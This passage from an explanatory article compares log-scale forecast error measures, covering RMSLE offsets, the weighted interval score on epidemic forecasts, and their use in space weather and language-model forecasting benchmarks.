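The median doesn't measure how bad the worst half of the forecasts are, and those may matter most to a satellite operator. Morley and colleagues give the example of energetic protons from the Sun, which are near the background level most of the time. A forecast that always predicted the background level would score extremely well but miss every burst. *Omnidirectional Energetic Electron Fluxes from 150 km to 20,000 km* (2024) partly addresses this by reporting the 90th percentile of the error as well as the median. For its model of electrons near the Earth, the median error is a factor of about 1.4, equivalent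 to a median symmetric accuracy of 40%, and the 90th percentile is a factor of about 2.5.

The measure has spread beyond space weather. *ACIX II Aqua Metrics*, from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), uses it to compare satellite estimates of light from water with on-site measurements. But radiation-belt researchers still use other measures. *Forecasting megaelectron-volt electron flux in the Earth's outer radiation belt* (2026) uses logged values to calculate the share of variance its models explain, and ordinary percentage errors to compare forecasts with observations point by point.

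### Zeros and the choice of offset

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the log ratio fails if either the forecast or the actual value is zero. Morley and colleagues suggest raising every value below an instrument's detection limit to that limit. If a detector cannot distinguish 0 from 3 particles, for example, a forecast of 2 and a reading of 0 are both raised to the same value, and the error is zero. This makes sense for instrument readings but not for sales, because a month without sales is a true zero.

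The more common solution is to add 1 to every value before taking logarithms. The root mean squared logarithmic error does this:

RMSLE = √( mean of (log(1 + f) − log(1 + y))² )

RMSLE is finite whenever the data and forecasts are zero or positive. If a series is always zero, a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.095. On the series modelled on the Danish hydroelectric data, the same error had a MASE of about 100 million.

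But the 1 is in the units of the data, as it is in MLAE. The table shows log(f + a) − log(y + a) for three values of the offset a.

| Actual value | Forecast | a = 0.01 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.62 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the actual value is far above the offset a, a forecast of twice that value scores 0.69, as it would without an offset. When the values are far below a, the score is roughly the error in the data's units divided by a. A small offset lets the score measure relative error for more of the data, but it makes forecasting one when the actual value is zero count almost seven times as much as forecasting twice a large value.

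The offset can also reverse a ranking when the units change. Suppose one product sells 10 and another sells 10,000. One forecaster predicts 20 for the small product and is exactly right about the large one. A second forecaster is exactly right about the small product and predicts 15,000 for the large one. If sales are counted in single units, their nonzero errors on the log scale are 0.65 and 0.41, so the second forecaster ranks higher. If sales are counted in thousands, the errors are 0.01 and 0.37, so the first forecaster ranks higher. Without an offset, the errors would be 0.69 and 0.41 in any unit.

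As with MLAE, the remedy is an offset stated as an amount, such as 10 boxes, and converted whenever the data's units change.

On intermittent series, the forecast that minimizes RMSLE is exp(mean of log(1 + y)) − 1, which is neither the mean nor the median. For the product that sells 10 units on four days out of ten, it is 1.6 units, while the mean is 4 and the median is 0. If the firm counts in packs of ten, the best forecast rises to 3.2 units. Both forecasts are too low for a stock planner who needs the average.

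Negative values are still a problem. A ratio means little when the actual value is −2 and the forecast is 1, and log(1 + y) is undefined when y is −1 or less. Adding an offset large enough to make every value positive allows the calculation, but if the offset is much larger than the original values, the score is approximately the absolute error divided by a constant.

### Scoring epidemic forecasts

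Epidemics give a more specific reason for taking logarithms. Early in an outbreak, cases tend to grow exponentially, so a forecaster is in effect estimating a growth rate. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that absolute errors then penalize overestimates of the growth rate more than underestimates.

Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 cases a week and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week, so after four weeks there are 1,000 × exp(0.8), or 2,226. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 1,492, and one who assumes 0.3 predicts 3,320. Their growth rates are equally wrong, but their absolute errors are about 730 and 1,100. Their log ratios are −0.4 and 0.4. In general, for a forecast t weeks ahead,

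|log f − log y| = t × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

where both rates are averages over the t weeks.

Bosse and colleagues tested the approach on data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from research teams. They used forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022 by seven models for 32 locations, one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles. The hub scored these with the weighted interval score (WIS), an approximation of CRPS that combines the error of the median, the width of the predicted ranges and a penalty for observations outside them. Bosse and colleagues calculated the WIS on the original counts and again after applying log(x + 1) to all forecasts and observations.

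On the original scale, large outbreaks dominated the average scores. For forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, a tenfold increase in the median forecast was associated with a weighted interval score about 7.5 times as high. On the log scale, the expected scores for median forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of only about 2.

The log scale also changed how much each phase counted. Forecasts that kept rising after a peak contributed heavily to the original scores because the numbers were large. On the log scale they counted less, and failures to predict an upswing from a low level counted more. A health ministry may want to know about missed upswings, since it still has time to act.

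Switching to the log scale usually left the ranking of the models on a single forecast about the same, but it noticeably changed their rankings on average scores. The hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted models, came first on both scales. ILM-EKF's case forecasts did better on the log scale because they had often been too high. The hub's simple baseline did worse because its ranges often included zero. With an offset of 1, a range from 0 to 500 has a width of 6.2 on the log scale, while a range from 50 to 500 has a width of 2.3. Raising the offset to 10, which Bosse and colleagues suggest in such situations, gives widths of 3.9 and 2.1.

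They also varied the offset. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest locations had the most weight in the average. With an offset of ten times the median count, the weights resembled those on the original scale. As a rule of thumb, they say that an offset has little effect on the logarithm of values more than five times its size, and a negligible effect above fifty times. The effect on errors is somewhat larger at the lower limit. If the actual value is five times the offset, a forecast of twice that value scores 0.61 instead of 0.69.

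Bosse and colleagues recommend scores on the log scale as a complement to scores on the original scale, not a replacement. Log-scale scores are unreliable when counts are zero or very small, and they can give places with few cases more weight than their importance for public health justifies. The comparison also excluded about 13% of the observations, mostly as data anomalies, and a few wildly wrong forecasts.

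Taking the logarithm of the forecasts and observations before scoring preserves the incentive to report uncertainty honestly, but taking the logarithm of the score itself removes that incentive. In a simulation where the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, the average CRPS was lowest for forecasts that used the correct value of 1, whether or not the values were logged before scoring. The average logarithm of CRPS was lowest for forecasts that used 0.9, so forecasters could improve their scores by understating their uncertainty.

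A later comparison shows that the choice of scale can change which forecasts score better. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, collected forecasts from 90 volunteers over thirteen weeks in the summer of 2021 and combined them. For cases two weeks ahead, the volunteers' combined WIS was 5% higher (worse) than the hub ensemble's on the original scale but 9% lower on the log scale. The hub had tended to forecast fewer cases, which helped its scores after the July peak but hurt them while numbers were rising. For deaths, self-described experts scored better than the other volunteers on the original scale but worse on the log scale. Thirteen weeks are too few to settle which group forecasts better, especially as forecasts around a single peak dominated the case scores on the original scale.

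### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Epidemic forecasters still use both scales. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) calculates the WIS on base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.3 in the median forecast means it was off by a factor of two. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) sums the WIS without taking logarithms. The official American ensemble's total rose from 197,834 in the 2023–24 season to 554,066 in 2024–25. Such totals depend on both how many people fall ill and how good the forecasts are, so they are suitable for comparing models within a season but not for comparing the difficulty or quality of forecasting between seasons.

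Benchmarks for language models cover a wider mix of quantities. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models answer each numerical question with a range that should contain the true value. The benchmark scores the logarithms of the range's limits so that questions with large numbers do not dominate. The formula has no offset, so a range that starts at zero has an infinite score.

Taking logarithms removes the units, but some questions still influence the average more than others. A range from 20,000 to 21,000 for a stock index has a width of 0.05 on the log scale, while a range from 10 to 40 for an earthquake count has a width of 1.4. The earthquake question can therefore affect the average far more, even if both ranges express the same doubt relative to how much each quantity normally varies.

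*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which also tests AI forecasts of future events, keeps the WIS in each question's own units and never averages it across questions. It compares systems within each question and builds the overall ranking from those comparisons. This method needs no logarithm or offset and works for negative quantities. But if the comparisons record only which system won, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.
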